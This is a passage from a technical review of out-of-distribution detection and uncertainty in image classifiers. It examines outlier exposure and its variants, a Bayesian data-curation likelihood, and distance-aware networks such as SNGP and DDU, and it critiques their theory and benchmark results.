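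Choi and colleagues report that the method reached an average AUROC of 99.2% when the auxiliary images came from the same source as the unknown test images, against 81.1% for outlier exposure with general web images. The networks were trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on four other datasets. This comparison mostly shows the value of drawing outliers from the same source as the test images.

The results were much weaker when known and unknown classes came from the same dataset. When half of CIFAR-10's classes were known and half unknown, AUROC rose from 75.7% for ordinary softmax confidence to 81.2%. With CIFAR-100 divided the same way, it fell from 75.4% to 74.3%. The auxiliary images included the classes the detector had to find, so even a well-matched auxiliary set does not guarantee separation of near-OOD inputs in practice. Detection also improved as the share of unknown images grew, so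 the known images in that set did hurt detection somewhat.

### Inputs that neither dataset covers

If an input has zero density in both the training distribution and the surrogate distribution, m is 0/0 and every prediction gives the same loss. The loss therefore determines the best prediction only where training data or surrogates lie. Elsewhere, the prediction depends on the network's *inductive bias*, meaning how its architecture and training lead it to generalise. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee applies only to inputs that the auxiliary set represents.

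Surrogates that cover the whole input space do not solve the problem. Uniform random noise has the same positive density at every image, so m is defined everywhere. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that m then ranks images exactly as the density of the training distribution does. They trained a network to tell CIFAR-10 from such noise, and it had an AUROC of 100% on new noise but an average of 45.9% on seven other test sets, slightly worse than guessing. Random noise almost never resembles a photograph, so a finite sample gives the network no information about photographs of unknown objects.

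A narrow set of real images can fail in the same way. After outlier exposure with house numbers as the surrogates, a CIFAR-10 network accepted only 0.03% of new house numbers at the usual threshold, but its FPR95 on the other test sets averaged 63.7%, compared with 66.4% for an ordinary network. FPR95 fell from 63% to 41% on smoothed noise but rose from 76% to 92% on uniform noise. Bitterwolf and colleagues also warn that resizing the two sets of images by different methods can ruin training, because the network learns to recognise the resizing and nothing that carries over to other data.

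Li and colleagues show how this depends on which outliers are used. They trained a network on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a background class. The network put bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, in the background class, but it failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are more similar to porcupines.

Inductive bias can also help lower confidence on outliers. In the network with a separate in-or-out output, no term in the loss rewarded flatter class probabilities on outliers. Detecting outliers by the softmax confidence of its class outputs still gave an average FPR95 of 29.3% for CIFAR-10, compared with 53.0% after ordinary training. Learning to recognise outliers changed the shared features enough to lower the network's confidence on many outliers.

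### Accuracy on shifted images of known classes

The two datasets may also fail to cover covariate-shifted images. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with surrogate outliers from 597 classes that do not overlap with CIFAR-10. Outlier exposure lowered the network's accuracy on covariate-shifted images by over 10%.

The formula for the optimum doesn't predict this loss of accuracy. Adding (1 − m)/K to every class leaves their order unchanged, so wherever m is above zero, the optimal prediction still picks the most probable label. The loss must come from a failure to reach the optimum or from inputs for which the formula doesn't determine the label. The network probably treats a blurred dog like one of the surrogates, which pushes its logits together until small errors determine which class comes first.

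The effect on ordinary test images is much smaller. With the same training data, surrogates and architecture, *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.6% accuracy after outlier exposure and 95.1% after ordinary training. A check on familiar images could therefore miss most of the damage.

The harm also depends on which inputs get uniform labels. In a second version of their method, Choi and colleagues lowered the classifier's confidence only on validation images it had misclassified. The resulting network was 59.4% accurate on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, compared with 56.4% for the original network and 57.6% for one fine-tuned on the validation images with their correct labels. The misclassified images came from the known classes, so training on them did not encourage the network to treat unusual examples of those classes, such as an odd-looking dog, as outliers.

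### Softer labels for outliers

Wan and colleagues argue that uniform labels remove useful information. A school bus is an outlier for a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks, but it resembles a truck more than a cat. A uniform label discards this similarity, a problem they call *over-softening*. Their method, Adaptive Confidence Outlier Exposure (AOE), replaces the uniform label with the network's prediction, softened by dividing the logits by a temperature T above 1 that is learned during training.

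Their first theorem gives an upper limit on the separation margin, the average confidence on in-distribution inputs minus the average confidence on outliers. They interpret it as evidence that excessive flattening reduces the margin. But softmax confidence over K classes can't fall below 1/K, so for a given confidence on familiar inputs, a uniform prediction on outliers gives the largest possible margin. Any disadvantage of uniform labels must therefore come from worse predictions on familiar inputs or on outliers not used in training, and an upper limit on the margin does not show that this happens.

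The second theorem compares a single training update under the two kinds of label. Suppose there are two classes, the logits for an outlier differ by 2, and the learning rate is η. A uniform label reduces the gap by 0.76η, while a label softened with T = 4 reduces it by 0.52η. The softened label preserves more of the gap, but only for that update. The method recomputes the label from the new prediction each time, and a prediction equals its own softened version only when all the logits are equal. For an input that occurs only among the outliers, training therefore still moves the prediction toward the uniform distribution, but more slowly.

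AOE did improve detection. These are the average FPR95 figures on OpenOOD, a standard set of benchmarks.

| Training data | Test images | Outlier exposure | AOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near OOD | 19.8% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far OOD | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near OOD | 30.7% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far OOD | 54.8% | 46.1% |
| ImageNet-200 | Near OOD | 52.6% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far OOD | 35.2% | 33.1% |

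It is less clear that the gains come from preserving relations between classes. Wan and colleagues also tried random soft labels, which contain no information about what an outlier resembles. On CIFAR-10 these gave 19.2% for near OOD and 14.0% for far OOD, about the same as uniform labels. On CIFAR-100 they gave 30.4% and 50.2%, slightly better than uniform labels. Even random single-class labels came close, with 20.5% and 15.5% on CIFAR-10. This fits the form of the loss, because the average cross-entropy with labels drawn evenly at random equals the cross-entropy with the uniform distribution, so the optimum is the same. AOE still beat the random soft labels by 0.3 to 4.1 points, so preserving relations between classes may explain part of the gains.

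### Outliers made from the training data

In *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples Against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2026) keep the uniform labels but generate the outliers from the training images, so they need no outside dataset. Their method uses optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another.

An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, turns each training image into a short vector. The method then uses optimal transport to move a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, onto these vectors with as little total movement as possible. This divides the space into cells, and every point in a cell moves to the same training vector. At the boundary between two cells, the destination jumps from one vector to another. The method selects boundaries where the two vectors point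 in very different directions, takes a weighted average of the vectors and decodes it into an image. The resulting outliers are blends of dissimilar training images. They make up half of each training batch, and the loss penalizes non-uniform predictions on them.

Tang and colleagues describe this as a theoretical link between optimal transport and overconfidence. The results they cite concern the transport map, which is discontinuous at such boundaries. These results don't involve a classifier, so they can't show that a classifier is overconfident there. That claim is a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is experimental.

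The table gives results for networks trained on CIFAR-10, including average softmax confidence on three kinds of unfamiliar image.

| | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure | Optimal-transport samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence on house numbers | 84.2% | 55.8% | 13.2% |
| Confidence on CIFAR-100 | 86.0% | 80.9% | 64.8% |
| Confidence on noise | 85.6% | 10.1% | 16.2% |
| Error on CIFAR-10 test images | 5.8% | 6.8% | 7.5% |

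Confidence fell sharply on house numbers and less on CIFAR-100, whose images are closer to the training data. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, confidence fell from 48.3% to 9.3% on house numbers but rose from 56.3% to 61.9% on CIFAR-10.

In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the method raised test error from 5.8% to 7.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.0% to 27.7% on CIFAR-100, although they state that it does not sacrifice accuracy. Blends of training images may lie close to real images, and where the two overlap, the uniform labels conflict with the correct ones.

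## Reading entropy as expected disagreement between annotators

Outlier exposure fits awkwardly into Bayesian theory. It trains a network to make flat predictions on outliers, and a flat prediction from one setting of the weights counts as aleatoric uncertainty. But Bayesian work usually associates unfamiliar inputs with epistemic uncertainty. D'Angelo and Henning consider aleatoric uncertainty "of little interest" for detecting such inputs. *Logit Disagreement* (2025) gives the usual reasoning that OOD inputs don't resemble the training data, so epistemic uncertainty about them should be high.

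Training on outliers can remove that epistemic uncertainty. When two ensemble members confidently disagree about an outlier, most of the entropy of their averaged prediction is mutual information. If training on outliers makes both members predict 50/50, the entropy stays high but the mutual information falls to zero. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes this as a shift from epistemic to aleatoric uncertainty that makes predictive entropy a more reliable score.

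A second difficulty is that a Bayesian network learns through a likelihood, the probability of the observed data under each setting of the weights, and the usual outlier losses were not derived as likelihoods. Adding outliers without labels doesn't help, because Ganev and Aitchison (2020) prove in *Semi-supervised learning objectives as log-likelihoods in a generative model of data curation* that an unlabelled input gives no information about the weights of a standard Bayesian classifier. The class probabilities sum to 1 whatever the weights are, so observing the input doesn't change the probability of any setting.

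*Bayesian OOD detection with aleatoric uncertainty and outlier exposure* (Wang and Aitchison, 2021) addresses both difficulties by modelling how people decide which images to put in a dataset.

### Curation as a unanimous vote

The model comes from *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (Aitchison, 2020). Each candidate image goes to S annotators, who must each choose one of K classes. The image enters the dataset only if they all agree. If the classes are "cat" and "dog" and the image shows a radio, there is no right answer, so the annotators choose at random. Wang and Aitchison classify this randomness as aleatoric, because knowing more about the radio would not settle whether it is a cat or a dog.

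Let p_y be the probability that one annotator chooses class y, which the network's softmax output estimates. If the annotators choose independently and with the same probabilities, they all choose y with probability p_y^S. The chance that the dataset discards the image is therefore

u = 1 − Σ p_y^S

This is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when the prediction is uniform. For two classes:

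| Prediction | Entropy | Chance of discarding, S = 3 | Chance of discarding, S = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.998 |
| 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

High entropy thus means that people forced to label the image would probably disagree. Ganev and Aitchison show that the log of the chance that all S annotators agree is at least −(S − 1)H(p), where H(p) is the entropy. An image with very low entropy is therefore unlikely to be discarded.

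The two measures can still rank images differently. With S = 10, the chance of discarding the image is 0.998 for the prediction (0.5, 0.5, 0) and 0.994 for (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The second prediction has the higher entropy. When S is large, the largest probability dominates the sum, so u behaves more like softmax confidence.

### A likelihood for outliers

The model adds an outcome, "discarded", whose probability depends on the weights. A labelled image contributes S log p_y, the usual cross-entropy term multiplied by S, to the log-likelihood, and a discarded image contributes log u. Multiplying the likelihood by a prior over the weights gives a Bayesian version of outlier exposure. Wang and Aitchison use surrogate outliers because nobody has the images that curation rejected.

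In the simplest case, this likelihood reproduces ordinary outlier exposure. With two classes and two annotators, u = 2p(1 − p), so

log u = log 2 + log p + log(1 − p)

The outlier exposure penalty is −½[log p + log(1 − p)], so log u equals minus twice that penalty, plus a constant. The labelled term is also doubled, so maximising the likelihood is the same as minimising the outlier exposure loss with λ = 1, even though that loss was chosen on intuitive grounds.

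With more classes and annotators, the two losses can differ greatly. Suppose a network with ten classes gives one of them 0.7 on an outlier and spreads the rest evenly. The outlier exposure penalty is 3.10, well above its minimum of 2.30. With S = 10, however, u is already 0.97, so −log u is only 0.03 above its near-zero minimum. The uniform prediction is still the best one under the curation model, but once no class has a high probability, moving closer to uniform barely lowers the loss. The model therefore supports avoiding confidence on such images much more strongly than it supports making the prediction uniform.

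Wang and Aitchison also add a bias c to log u and rescale the outcomes so that their probabilities sum to 1:

P(discarded) = e^c · u / (e^c · u + 1 − u)

The bias c, which the network learns during training, multiplies the odds of discarding an image by e^c. It is needed because a larger S implies that curation discards more images, but the researcher decides how many outliers to include in training. With S = 3 and c = −1, the chance of discarding falls from 0.75 to 0.52 for a 50/50 prediction and from 0.14 to 0.06 for a 95/5 prediction. For given values of p, the bias doesn't change how the images rank, but unless c is zero, the result is not the chance that S people would disagree.

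### Detection results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Wang and Aitchison first tried the model on two crescent-shaped classes of points in a plane. Without outliers in training, the network was certain almost everywhere except near the decision boundary, so it treated nearly the whole plane as having a well-defined label. After they trained it with a ring of outliers, it was confident near the crescents and uncertain farther away. The uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs therefore came from training on outliers, not from interpreting entropy as disagreement.

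For images, they trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, used a low-resolution version of ImageNet as the surrogates, and set S to 10. They compared their method with ordinary outlier exposure and with a Bayesian network trained without outliers. They raised the Bayesian baseline's likelihood to the power of ten to match the factor of S in their own likelihood. All three methods used the entropy of the average prediction as the score. The table gives mean AUROCs over six random seeds.

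| Training data | Test images | Bayesian network | Outlier exposure | Wang and Aitchison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 90.4% | 93.3% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 89.4% | 88.2% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 91.7% | 95.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers (SVHN) | 81.0% | 77.9% | 89.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 76.0% | 75.2% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 93.2% | 80.1% | 100.0% |

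Their method also scored 100% on another kind of noise and on computer-generated blobs. These figures date from 2021 and cover only small images and test sets that look very different from the training data. They don't show how well the method detects new kinds of object in otherwise similar photographs.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the curation model. The new method differs from outlier exposure both in its loss and in averaging predictions over sampled networks (twelve under the published schedule). A Bayesian network trained with the ordinary outlier exposure penalty, or a single network trained with the curation likelihood, would have separated these effects. The outlier exposure baseline looks weak too. On CIFAR-100 it did worse than the Bayesian network on four of the five test sets, even though it had trained on outliers and the Bayesian network had not.

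### How real datasets were curated

The model simplifies how CIFAR-10 was labelled. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (Noci, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reports that the instructions told labellers to reject pictures with several equally prominent objects. Labellers could therefore decline to answer, whereas in the model they have to guess. The papers describing the dataset don't report how many people labelled each image or whether they all had to agree.

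The choice of S = 10 rests on indirect evidence. Aitchison examined a later project in which about 50 people labelled each CIFAR-10 test image. All of them agreed on almost half of the images, and more than three-quarters of the images had at most two dissenters. Aitchison concluded that the effective S was large, possibly above 10, but noted that it can't be estimated without knowing which images the curators started with.

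Aitchison originally wanted to explain the *cold posterior effect*, in which Bayesian networks predict better when researchers artificially sharpen the distribution over weights. Raising the likelihood to the power S sharpens this distribution in a similar way. In support of this explanation, Aitchison found that sharpening helped much more on galaxy images chosen for high agreement between volunteers than on randomly chosen ones.

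Noci and colleagues found no cold posterior effect on CIFAR-10 or SVHN, both curated datasets, when they trained without data augmentation (altered copies of the training images). With simulated annotators, they produced the effect only when they curated the test set as well as the training set. Curation can cause the effect, but it doesn't seem to be the main cause on these two datasets. This weakens the case for S = 10, but not the simpler claim that people disagree about images with no proper label.

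Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022) note in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* that the standard classification likelihood cannot express a prior belief about how noisy the labels are. They found that explicitly accounting for aleatoric uncertainty significantly improved Bayesian networks. This is another reason to sharpen the likelihood on clean data, and it does not depend on a vote among annotators.

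### Independent and identical annotators

The formula for u also assumes that annotators choose labels with the network's probabilities. Suppose people can see a detail that the network misses, and they unanimously label half of a group of similar pictures as cats and the other half as dogs. The network can't tell the two halves apart, so it predicts 50/50 for every picture. With S = 10, the formula gives a 0.998 chance of discarding each picture, but the real annotators agree on all of them, so none would be discarded. The network's entropy here reflects its limitations, not disagreement between people.

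Annotators may also agree about an image that has no proper label. If the only choices are cat, dog and truck, most people would probably call a school bus a truck. If each of ten annotators chooses truck with probability 0.9, all ten do so 35% of the time, in which case the bus enters the dataset labelled as a truck. The argument for a uniform prediction depends on the stronger assumption that people choose evenly among the classes, which is more plausible for a radio than for a bus.

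### Surrogates that passed curation

The surrogate outliers fit the model poorly because ImageNet's creators also required several annotators to agree before including an image, though they used a different list of classes. Many of these images would still cause disagreement if people had to choose among the ten classes of CIFAR-10. But ImageNet contains dogs and trucks, which have a correct CIFAR-10 label. Unless researchers remove them, the likelihood treats clear pictures of dogs as images that annotators could not agree on.

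Real rejected images would probably include many borderline cases, such as a picture that might show a cat or a dog. The model therefore does not guarantee that a network trained on ImageNet surrogates has learned what curators rejected. The network's predictions on other outliers depend on generalisation, as they do after ordinary outlier exposure.

### Inputs with a known label

Wang and Aitchison limit their claim to inputs without a well-defined label, which they call a subset of OOD inputs. Annotators would agree on a blurry dog, so the model favours a confident prediction of "dog". This avoids one fault of requiring a uniform prediction on every unfamiliar input. But the model also gives no reason to expect aleatoric uncertainty to reveal covariate shift. If the network has never seen such blurred pictures and classifies the dog as a cat, any warning has to come from epistemic uncertainty.

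The opposite problem arises when familiar inputs are ambiguous. The curation model assumes that the dataset has already excluded such inputs, but DirtyMNIST, a set of handwritten digits, includes them. *Logit Disagreement* shows that the entropy of ordinary networks could not efficiently separate these digits from pictures of clothing.

This reading can be tested on facial expressions, which annotators often label differently. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that annotator disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.66 with aleatoric uncertainty and 0.59 with epistemic uncertainty. This supports reading aleatoric uncertainty as expected disagreement. But the OOD inputs had high epistemic uncertainty, and no threshold on a single score could separate them from ambiguous faces, so a system that must treat the two groups differently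 needs both kinds of uncertainty. The result doesn't contradict Wang and Aitchison's narrower claim, because the tests included corrupted images, which may still have a correct label.

### Other Bayesian uses of outliers and disagreement

A Bayesian network can also learn from outliers without a model of curation. Adding a background class, for example, gives each outlier an ordinary label and therefore an ordinary likelihood. *Be Bayesian by Attachments to Catch More Uncertainty* (2023) cites Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig for comprehensive ways to build outlier exposure into Bayesian networks. In 2021, these three researchers suggested that Bayesian networks had fallen behind on OOD detection because, unlike the best non-Bayesian methods, the networks had never been trained on OOD data. They tried four ways of including such data, and the resulting networks were competitive with recent non-Bayesian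 ones.

Their results support Wang and Aitchison's practical conclusion that Bayesian networks benefit from outliers, and suggest that the benefit doesn't depend on the explanation involving annotators. The curation model adds a reason to lower confidence in the known classes themselves, whereas a background class would take probability from all of them.

Later work has also questioned whether disagreement between annotators is purely aleatoric. In *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, Wang and Chau (2026) treat this disagreement as evidence that the true label probabilities are uncertain. If seven of ten annotators call a picture a cat, their method allows every distribution that gives "cat" a probability of at least 0.7. It trains one output against the least favourable of these distributions and another against the most favourable, and measures epistemic uncertainty as the distance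 between the two predictions.

Both classifications can be right. Ten votes leave some doubt about whether 70% of all annotators would say "cat", and more votes would reduce that doubt. But even if we knew the figure was exactly 70%, we couldn't be sure how the next annotator would answer. The radio has this second kind of uncertainty. Asking a thousand people would establish that their answers are split, and the right prediction would still be spread across the classes.

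## Whether distance from the training data can justify a single network

Unlike outlier exposure, distance-aware networks need only the training data, and they become less confident as an input gets farther from it. Liu and colleagues derive this aim from their minimax rule, which uses the network's prediction inside its domain and a uniform prediction outside it. To follow the rule, a network must estimate the probability m that an input lies inside the domain, and they reason that this estimate requires a good notion of the input's distance from the training data.

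### The definition and the claim of necessity

A predictive distribution is called *distance aware* if some summary of it, such as its entropy, is a monotonic function of d(x), the average distance from the input x to the training inputs. The distance must suit the data. For sentences, it should reflect differences in meaning. Ordinary classifiers are not distance aware because their confidence depends on distance from the decision boundaries, so they can be very confident about an input far from both the boundaries and the data.

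Liu and colleagues call distance awareness a necessary condition for the minimax solution, but they argue for this only informally, and their definition uses the average distance to the training inputs. Suppose half the training inputs lie at −10 on a line and half at 10. The average distance to them is 10 at every point from −10 to 10, so a distance-aware model must be as uncertain in the empty middle as on the data. Their 2020 paper averages squared distances instead, which makes the middle closer (100) than the data (200). To recognise whether an input is in the domain, a model needs its distance to the nearest training inputs. Their standard example of a distance-aware model, a Gaussian process with a radial basis function kernel, violates the definition in this case because its uncertainty depends on nearby data.

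The minimax rule can violate it too. With two classes, the rule predicts 50/50 both for an ambiguous training image and for every input outside the domain, so you can't tell from any summary of the prediction which input is far away. To apply the rule, the network must recognise unfamiliar inputs, and measuring distance is one plausible way to do that.

### Feature collapse

Distance between features can help identify unfamiliar inputs only if the features preserve what distinguishes those inputs from familiar ones. In *feature collapse*, a network maps unfamiliar inputs onto the features of familiar ones. Ordinary training allows this because the loss rewards the network only for separating the known classes.

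Suppose each input has two measurements and the label depends only on the first. A network that ignores the second can classify perfectly, but it gives (3, 500) the same features as (3, 0), even if the second measurement never exceeded 1 in training. This is one cause of the feature overlap that Pearce and colleagues found more harmful, on average, than extrapolation. According to Liu and colleagues, driving the training loss towards zero also stretches the feature space along the few directions that separate the classes, which leaves the network insensitive to changes in other directions.

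To prevent collapse, they ask for limits on both sides (a *bi-Lipschitz* condition):

L₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x, x′)

where h(x) is the feature vector and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The lower limit keeps different inputs apart. The upper limit stops the features from overreacting to trivial changes such as faint pixel noise.

### Spectral normalisation and its bound

Their method, the *spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process* (SNGP), makes two changes to an ordinary network. One of them restricts the weights of the hidden layers. In a residual network, each block adds a correction g(x) to its input x. Suppose the corrections for two inputs never differ by more than α times the distance between those inputs. The block then multiplies that distance by at least 1 − α and at most 1 + α. After L blocks, the limits are

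L₁ = (1 − α)^L and L₂ = (1 + α)^L

The *spectral norm* of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. At each training step, SNGP estimates this norm and scales the matrix down if the norm exceeds a chosen limit, which limits α.

The guarantee is loose. With α = 0.5 and ten blocks, the limits are about 0.001 and 58, so two pairs of inputs equally far apart could have feature distances that differ by a factor of 59,000. The lower limit rules out exact collapse but permits near-collapse. With α = 0.1 the limits tighten to 0.35 and 2.6, but each block then changes its input so little that the network may classify poorly. At α = 1 the lower limit is zero, because a block could then apply the correction g(x) = −x, which erases the input.

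The theorem also requires the features to have as many dimensions as the input. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, while ResNet-18 has 512 features. A continuous function from 3,072 dimensions to 512 must give some different inputs the same features, so the lower limit fails for them. Liu and colleagues accept that strict preservation of distance is impossible and probably undesirable, since a classifier has to discard some information. They tune the limit on the spectral norm using validation data, so a trained network may not meet the theorem's condition on α.

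### The Gaussian process output layer

SNGP also replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. It measures the similarity of two feature vectors h and h′ by the kernel exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2), which is 1 for identical vectors, 0.14 at a distance of 2 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. An exact Gaussian process would need the similarity between every pair of training inputs, which takes too much computation for large datasets. SNGP instead passes h through a set of cosine functions with fixed random weights (1,024 of them in the experiments) to produce a vector φ. The dot product of two such vectors approximates the kernel, so the output layer becomes an ordinary linear layer on φ, which trains together with the rest of the network.

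A Laplace approximation then puts a Gaussian distribution over the weights of this linear layer. For two classes, its inverse covariance is

Σ⁻¹ = τI + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φᵢφᵢᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, τ comes from the prior, the sum runs over the training inputs, and pᵢ is the predicted probability for input i. The variance of the logit for a new input is s² = φᵀΣφ. It is small when φ resembles the training vectors and large when it does not. It also depends on more than distance, because a training input with pᵢ = 0.99 contributes only 4% as much to the sum as one with pᵢ = 0.5.

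Finally, the network divides the logit by √(1 + πs²/8), using the probit approximation that Kristiadi and colleagues also used. The table is for an exact Gaussian process with a single training input. The logit at that input is 4, and the variance rises from 0 to at most 10.

| Distance in feature space | Mean logit | Variance | Confidence ignoring variance | Confidence with variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
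| 0 | 4.00 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 2.43 | 6.3 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 9.8 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 10.0 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The variance matters most at moderate distances, because farther away the logit itself returns to zero, as it does in the radial basis function networks that Hein and colleagues analysed. This limit holds only for the exact kernel. With 1,024 random cosines, the approximate similarity to a distant input fluctuates around zero by about 0.03, and in a one-dimensional test by Liu and colleagues the approximation produced periodic ripples.

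### Which part of SNGP does the work

In 2022, Liu and colleagues tested each change separately. The table shows results for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and for a language model trained to recognise 150 kinds of request to a chatbot. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Network | Calibration error, corrupted CIFAR-10 | AUROC, house numbers (SVHN) | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, out-of-scope requests |
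|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3% | 94.6% | 89.3% | 89.7% |
| Spectral normalisation only | 15.0% | 94.5% | 89.4% | 92.2% |
| Gaussian process layer only | 10.0% | 96.4% | 90.2% | 94.1% |
| SNGP | 9.9% | 96.0% | 90.2% | 96.9% |
| Deep ensemble | 9.2% | 94.7% | 91.4% | 96.4% |

Both changes helped on text. On CIFAR-10, adding spectral normalisation, which is meant to prevent feature collapse, made no visible difference to how well the Gaussian process layer did. One possible reason is that residual connections already keep a network sensitive to changes in its input, as *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* points out.

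SNGP's largest gains were in calibration under covariate shift. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, it cut the calibration error from 25.8% to 6.0%, while a deep ensemble cut it to 14.6%. Some of this gain may come from rescaling the logits, not from distance. Liu and colleagues choose the overall size of the variance by minimising log loss on held-out images, and they note that this works much like temperature scaling. When *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* compared methods after temperature scaling, the ordinary network had a calibration error of 0.85% on normal CIFAR-10 images and SNGP had 1.8%. That comparison did not include calibration on shifted images.

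Data augmentation helped more than SNGP did. An ordinary network trained on altered copies of the CIFAR-10 images had a calibration error of 3.5% on corrupted images and an AUROC of 92.3% against CIFAR-100. Adding SNGP improved these figures only to 2.6% and 92.5%. Liu and colleagues explain the benefit of augmentation in terms of distance, because the network learns from the altered copies which changes leave a picture's meaning intact.

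### Distance between pixels and distance in meaning

Spectral normalisation limits how far features can move when the numbers in the input change, but it has no information about meaning, and the definition of distance awareness requires a distance that tracks meaning. Adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence's text but can reverse its meaning. A picture's pixels can also change a great deal without changing its content. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) reports that rotating a photograph of a scene by two degrees moved it about twenty times as far in pixel space as adding faint noise, although both versions still show the same scene.

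In 2020, Liu and colleagues wrote that the two-sided condition usually makes a network preserve meaningful distance rather than pixel distance. Their 2022 paper adds a proposition that limits on pixel distance imply looser limits on distance in meaning, but the constants depend on the pair of inputs. If two pictures are 20 times as far apart in pixels as in meaning, the upper limit of 58 becomes 1,160. If they have the same meaning but different pixels, no finite limit works. These limits allow a new photograph of a known dog to lie farther from the training features than a photograph of an unknown animal.

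Even a perfect measure of meaning would not be enough. A pickup truck is close in meaning to the trucks in CIFAR-10, so a distance-aware network should be fairly confident about it, even if a benchmark counts pickup trucks as an unknown class. Distance also doesn't determine m, because the probability that an input at a given distance lies inside the domain depends on how often familiar and unfamiliar inputs occur at that distance, and the training data contain no information about the unfamiliar ones.

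### Separate scores for ambiguity and unfamiliarity

*Deterministic uncertainty quantification* (DUQ), a method from 2020, represents each class by a centre in feature space and uses an input's similarity to the nearest centre as its confidence. It replaces spectral normalisation with a penalty that discourages the features from changing too slowly or too quickly with the input.

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* argues that DUQ does not distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. With the kernel used above, a digit halfway between a 1 and a 7, at a distance of 2 from both centres, has a similarity of 0.14 to each. A picture of a shoe at a distance of 2 from one centre and much farther from the others has the same similarity to its nearest centre. DUQ is also hard to train, and in the paper's experiments its training did not converge on CIFAR-100.

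The alternative, *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (DDU), keeps the ordinary softmax layer and uses spectral normalisation in the hidden layers. After training, it fits a Gaussian to the feature vectors of each class and adds the Gaussians together, weighted by class frequency, to get a density over features. Low density indicates epistemic uncertainty, which is a reason to distrust the prediction. If the density is high, softmax entropy measures how ambiguous the input is.

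The paper's argument for using two scores starts with an ensemble of two networks. Suppose both networks predict 50/50 for an ambiguous digit but confidently disagree about a shoe. The ensemble's mutual information correctly ranks the shoe as less familiar than the digit, but either network's softmax entropy ranks the shoe as more certain.

The general proposition follows because an ensemble's predictive entropy is the sum of its members' average softmax entropy and the mutual information. If two inputs have similar predictive entropy, the one with clearly higher mutual information must have lower average entropy, so at least one member gives it lower softmax entropy than it gives the other input.

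This proves that some networks rank the two inputs wrongly, but not that most do. The proof also requires the inputs to have similar predictive entropy, and familiar and unfamiliar images seldom do when the familiar ones come from a curated dataset such as CIFAR-10.

Feature density and softmax entropy can disagree when familiar data are ambiguous. In one experiment, a network chose which digits people should label next from a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. Choosing by feature density gave 70% accuracy after 240 labels, while choosing by softmax entropy never got above about 50%, because it kept selecting digits whose labels were inherently uncertain.

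A second proposition explains why DDU does not also use its Gaussians to classify. The parameters that give the best class probabilities need not give the best density, so one mixture model may not be good at both. DDU therefore leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, and it can flag an unfamiliar picture even when the network gives one class a probability of 99%. Its success is evidence for measuring unfamiliarity separately, but not for flattening predictions.

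### Results from 2021 and 2026

The next table compares AUROCs from *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) with those from *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, November 2026). The first four columns of results are for networks trained on CIFAR-10, and the last two are for ImageNet.

| Method | 2021, SVHN | 2021, CIFAR-100 | 2026, near OOD | 2026, far OOD | 2026, ImageNet near | 2026, ImageNet far |
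|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.4% | 89.4% | 87.2% | 91.2% | 77.7% | 77.9% |
| DUQ | 93.7% | 85.9% | 85.7% | 90.2% | – | – |
| SNGP | 94.0% | 91.1% | 84.7% | 88.4% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| DDU | 97.9% | 91.3% | 89.9% | 93.5% | 68.1% | 79.8% |
| Deep ensemble | 97.7% | 92.1% | 90.1% | 92.8% | 78.3% | 82.0% |

DDU beat the ordinary network in every column except near OOD on ImageNet, where it fell almost ten points behind. DUQ was worse than the ordinary network throughout. SNGP was worse in all four of the 2026 comparisons, which contradicts the gains its developers reported.

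Differences in procedure may explain part of this. Hofman and colleagues used each method's epistemic uncertainty as its score, while Liu and colleagues used softmax confidence for SNGP. The ImageNet networks also started from ordinary pretrained weights and were trained for only 20 more rounds, which may be too few to undo feature collapse. But the CIFAR-10 networks were trained from scratch, so pretraining can't explain SNGP's poor result there.

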